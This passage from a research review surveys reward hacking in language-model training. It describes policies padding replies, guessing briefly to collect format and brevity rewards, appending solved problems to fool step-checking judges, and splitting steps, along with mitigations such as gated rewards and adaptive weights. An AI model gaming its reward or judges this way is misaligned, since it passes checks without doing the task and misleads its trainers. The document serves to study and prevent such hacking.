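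SMORM did best in both tests, but a policy trained on its preference head had only one score to raise, so the difficulty of fooling several scores at once cannot explain that result. The ratings must have helped during reward model training, by changing the features that the backbone learned, which is also the explanation given in SMORM's theory.

Hacking also occurred on familiar prompts, in an experiment that drew both the preference pairs and the policy's prompts from Unified-Feedback. With an ordinary preference model as the reward, the gold score rose slowly during reinforcement learning and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With GRM, the gold score rose faster and then fell similarly. In best-of-n selection with Gemma 2B, the gold score fell with the ordinary model and levelled off with GRM. With either version of SMORM, the gold score kept rising in both tests.

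All these results depend on a gold judge that was a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Its developers had fine-tuned it on all of Unified-Feedback, including the pairs used to train the reward models in the familiar-prompt experiment. If the labels on those pairs are biased towards some superficial feature, responses with that feature would get higher proxy and gold scores. Human ratings of the final responses would have been a stronger test.

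### When each score is valid but their sum is not

A policy can also exploit the rule that combines the scores, even if every score is correct. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, September 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. A wrong answer that meets the format and length requirements scores (0, 1, 1), a total of 2, while a correct answer that fails both requirements totals only 1. The model could have received 3 by satisfying all three criteria, but format and length were much easier to learn.

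The shortcut then becomes hard to unlearn. GRPO compares eight responses to the same problem, and if all eight are wrong, the accuracy reward doesn't distinguish between them. If every problem were equally hard, this would happen in 9% of groups at 25.8% accuracy and in 47% at 9.0%.

A month later, Li and colleagues gave a formal definition. Let J be a policy's average combined reward and J* its average true reward. The combined reward exhibits multi-reward hacking if, for every policy π_f that maximises J, some other policy π satisfies

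J(π_f) > J(π) and J*(π_f) < J*(π)

Optimisation then prefers π_f even though π is better. This describes the combination and does not require a fault in any single reward.

Suppose a policy can either guess or solve a problem properly. A guess is always short and is correct 10% of the time. A proper solution is short and correct 10% of the time, long and correct 81% of the time, and long and wrong 9% of the time. With one point for correctness and one for brevity, guessing averages 0.10 + 1 = 1.10 points and solving averages 0.91 + 0.10 = 1.01. If correctness accounts for 90% of a response's true value and brevity for 10%, guessing is worth 0.19 and solving 0.83.

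Li and colleagues prove that an idealised version of GRPO, which replaces each random update with its average, always ends up guessing in such cases, whatever the starting policy. The proof covers any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for satisfying either one, as long as proper solutions sometimes fail and the two rewards sometimes differ.

A smaller weight on brevity would reverse the order in this example, but GRPO's normalization can cancel the effect of that smaller weight. If four responses are all wrong and only one is short, a weight of 0.1 gives rewards of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the short response an advantage of 1.73, the same as with a weight of 1. Reducing the weight therefore does not weaken the push towards brevity on hard problems, where correct answers are rare.

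Their remedy, trust-anchored gating (TAG), pays for the secondary reward only when the response earns the primary one:

reward = R_primary × (1 + λ R_secondary) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct one 0.5 and a short correct one 1. Guessing then earns 0.10 on average and solving earns 0.505. To choose the primary reward, TAG trains a copy of the policy on each reward alone for 300 steps and picks the reward whose copy moved least from the original. The reasoning is that an easily exploited reward pulls the policy towards unusual behaviour. TAG picked correctness in every test, because the copies trained on secondary rewards moved 2.8 to 23 times as far.

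The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of four attempts. One experiment rewarded answers shorter than 200 tokens. Another rewarded negative final answers, which is a deliberately flawed check because only about 5% of the correct answers are negative.

| Reward during training | Solved, with brevity reward | Mean length in tokens | Solved, with negative-answer reward |
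|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4 | 310 | 63.4 |
| Plain sum | 22.0 | 9 | 4.1 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3 | 9 | 61.6 |
| Each reward normalised before adding | 21.7 | 9 | 2.1 |
| TAG | 58.1 | 175 | 63.2 |

The brevity reward was legitimate, but every ungated combination led to bare guesses of about nine tokens. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 prevented the collapse for the negative-answer reward at this model size, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with them solved only 4.0% of problems, compared with 48.1% when trained on correctness alone. When Li and colleagues rewarded programs for speed as well as correctness, plain sums of the rewards produced fast programs that failed their tests, while TAG kept accuracy at the level of correctness-only training.

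Yuan and colleagues adjust the weights during training instead. Their method, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), gives an attribute more weight when its average lags behind the others, when its scores vary a great deal, or when it has stopped improving. The lag enters through

S_k = log(1 + e^(5 (m − m_k)))

where m_k is the average score on attribute k and m is the mean of those averages. Suppose accuracy averages 0.09 and format and length average 0.94 each. If the lag alone set the weights, and they added up to 3, accuracy would get about 2.6 and the others 0.2 each. The shortcut (0, 1, 1) would then earn 0.4, and a correct answer that fails the other checks would earn 2.6.

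Training Qwen3-4B with equal weights lowered its average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 55.9% to 37.5%, while training with AMRP raised it to 60.7%. Format compliance was 94.4% with equal weights and 70.2% with AMRP. The effect of equal weights depended on the starting model. For a weaker 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, they raised accuracy from 8.5% to 15.9%, and AMRP raised it to 18.6%.

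Normalising each reward before adding them gave 52.5% in these tests, far better than GRPO's usual order of adding first, although the same idea failed completely for Li and colleagues. One difference is that a guess of a few tokens received their full brevity reward, so the secondary reward was exceptionally easy to get.

Most of these rewards are automatic checks, not the outputs of a learned vector model. Yuan and colleagues ran one test with a learned vector model, training policies on HelpSteer2 prompts with ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. With equal weights, all three scores rose, and Qwen3-4B's average went from 57.9 to 78.9 out of 100. AMRP added only 0.6 points. The three attributes are so strongly correlated that improving one usually improves the others, so a policy has little opportunity to raise one score at the expense of another. But ArmoRM also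 supplied the test scores, so the experiment could not have shown whether a policy had learned to exploit ArmoRM.

A vector target is therefore most vulnerable to reward hacking when the sum rewards an attribute such as brevity or verbosity, which a policy can change without solving the task. Gating could help there too, but Li and colleagues proved their result only for two pass-or-fail rewards and left graded scores to future work.

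### Generative judges during training

The policy experiments with text-generating reward models all used judges that write an explanation and then a verdict, rather than attribute scores written as a string. A score string may have its own weakness because each score depends on those before it, so a response that inflates the helpfulness score could also raise the later scores.

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained a chatbot for emotional conversation and compared two reward models fine-tuned on the same preference data. One, WorldPM-72B, gives a scalar score. The other, a 32-billion-parameter generative judge, infers what the user needs, then decides whether the new reply is better than a reference reply.

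The scalar model was more accurate before policy training. It picked the preferred reply in 98.0% of familiar cases and 78.3% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 93.3% and 69.0% for the generative judge, which had to be right with the replies in both orders. During reinforcement learning, the policy learned to exploit WorldPM's preference for long replies. Reply length rose to the maximum within a few steps, and the reward rose with it. With the generative judge, the reward grew steadily and replies did not reach the maximum length. The comparison has no separate gold score, so the evidence of hacking comes from the replies' length and content.

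Policies in the same project did exploit other generative judges. To make the chatbot sound human, Zhang and colleagues first prompted a leading general-purpose model to classify each reply as written by a person or a machine. The reward kept rising while the replies became strange. The researchers made a test from these replies, and three leading models classified between 12.5% and 32.3% of them correctly.

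They then trained two judges of their own and found that a judge's accuracy on the collected exploits did not predict its resistance to new ones. The judge that read only the reply was right on 90.6% of the collected exploits, compared with 31.3% for the judge that also read the conversation. Yet the reply-only judge led to severe hacking, with a policy that sounded natural but ignored the logic of the conversation. The judge with context gave a better balance between naturalness and coherence.

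Mathematics allows a firmer check, because the correct answers serve as the gold standard. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained generative judges to assess solutions step by step and used them as rewards for a 7-billion-parameter policy. They found three exploits:

- The policy added a different, already solved problem to its answer. The judge assessed that problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real task fell almost to zero.
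- When part of the reward was the share of correct steps, the policy split simple operations into many steps.
- When the reward for each step shrank with the number of steps, the policy put the whole solution into one step.

The last two exploits came from the formulas that combined the judgements. One reward was 0.4 × (correct steps ÷ all steps) + 0.6 × verdict, where the verdict was 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. An incorrect solution with one error in four steps scores 0.30. Splitting its correct steps until the solution has twenty steps in total raises the score to 0.38 without fixing the error.

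Rahman and colleagues stopped the added problems by giving no reward unless the response had exactly one answer and nothing after it. They also based the reward on the final verdict alone. With these limits, the policy averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy rewarded for matching the known answers. Rewarding agreement with the majority of 16 of the policy's own solutions was less safe. Training collapsed after 150 steps as the policy learned to repeat the same wrong answer, which the majority vote then rewarded.

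Written explanations helped in Rahman and colleagues' study. On three benchmarks, the policy reached 41.1% with a judge that explained each step, 34.0% with one that only marked the steps and 33.5% with one that gave only a final verdict. Raychev and colleagues found the opposite for creative writing, where training with verdict-only judges usually produced better policies. A judge can work through a calculation in its explanation, but it has less to verify in a story. The two studies also trained their judges differently, and only Rahman and colleagues could check the outcome against known answers.

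Training a judge can make the final policy worse. In one experiment by Raychev and colleagues, the policy guided by a trained 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked at 803 Elo on the gold scale but fell to 501 by step 460, compared with 542 for the policy guided by the untrained judge.

### Separating the target from other causes

Part of the generative judge's advantage in Echo-N1 probably came from a coarser reward. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing only how they turned WorldPM's scores into rewards. Hacking began after about 3,000 samples when the reward was the raw score, and after about 4,000 when it was the probability of beating a reference reply. A binary reward, given only when the reply beat the reference, delayed hacking further.

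If three replies score 1, 3 and 6 points above the reference, their raw rewards keep those gaps, while the probabilities are 0.73, 0.95 and 0.998 and the binary rewards are all 1. Under the binary reward, a reply that already beats the reference gains nothing from further padding. A trainer can apply this binary rule to any target, but it only slowed the hacking of WorldPM, so a coarser reward is not the whole explanation.

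The training data mattered too. Zhang and colleagues trace WorldPM's bias to their preference pairs, in which the chosen reply was usually longer. The generative judge learned from the same pairs but passed on the bias less strongly. Its different base model and training method may have contributed to this, as may a second reward, for human-like style, which Zhang and colleagues mention only in the run with the generative judge.

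In the SMORM experiments, hacking varied with the base model. GRM failed in best-of-n selection with Gemma 2B, but with Mistral 7B and unfamiliar prompts, neither GRM nor the ordinary preference model showed clear hacking. A large backbone is not sufficient to prevent hacking, since WorldPM was hacked despite having 72 billion parameters. The policy's size also matters, and larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner. With the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, Raychev and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best gold score around step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, while smaller policies were still near their best at the end of training.

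The evidence that the target itself affects reward hacking is weaker. Attribute ratings made SMORM's single preference score more robust, which supports collecting attribute labels but not necessarily optimising a vector of scores. In Echo-N1, one generative judge held up longer than a scalar model, but other generative judges in the same project failed. None of these experiments trained reward models with scalar, vector and text-encoded targets on the same backbone and labels, then optimised the same policy against each.
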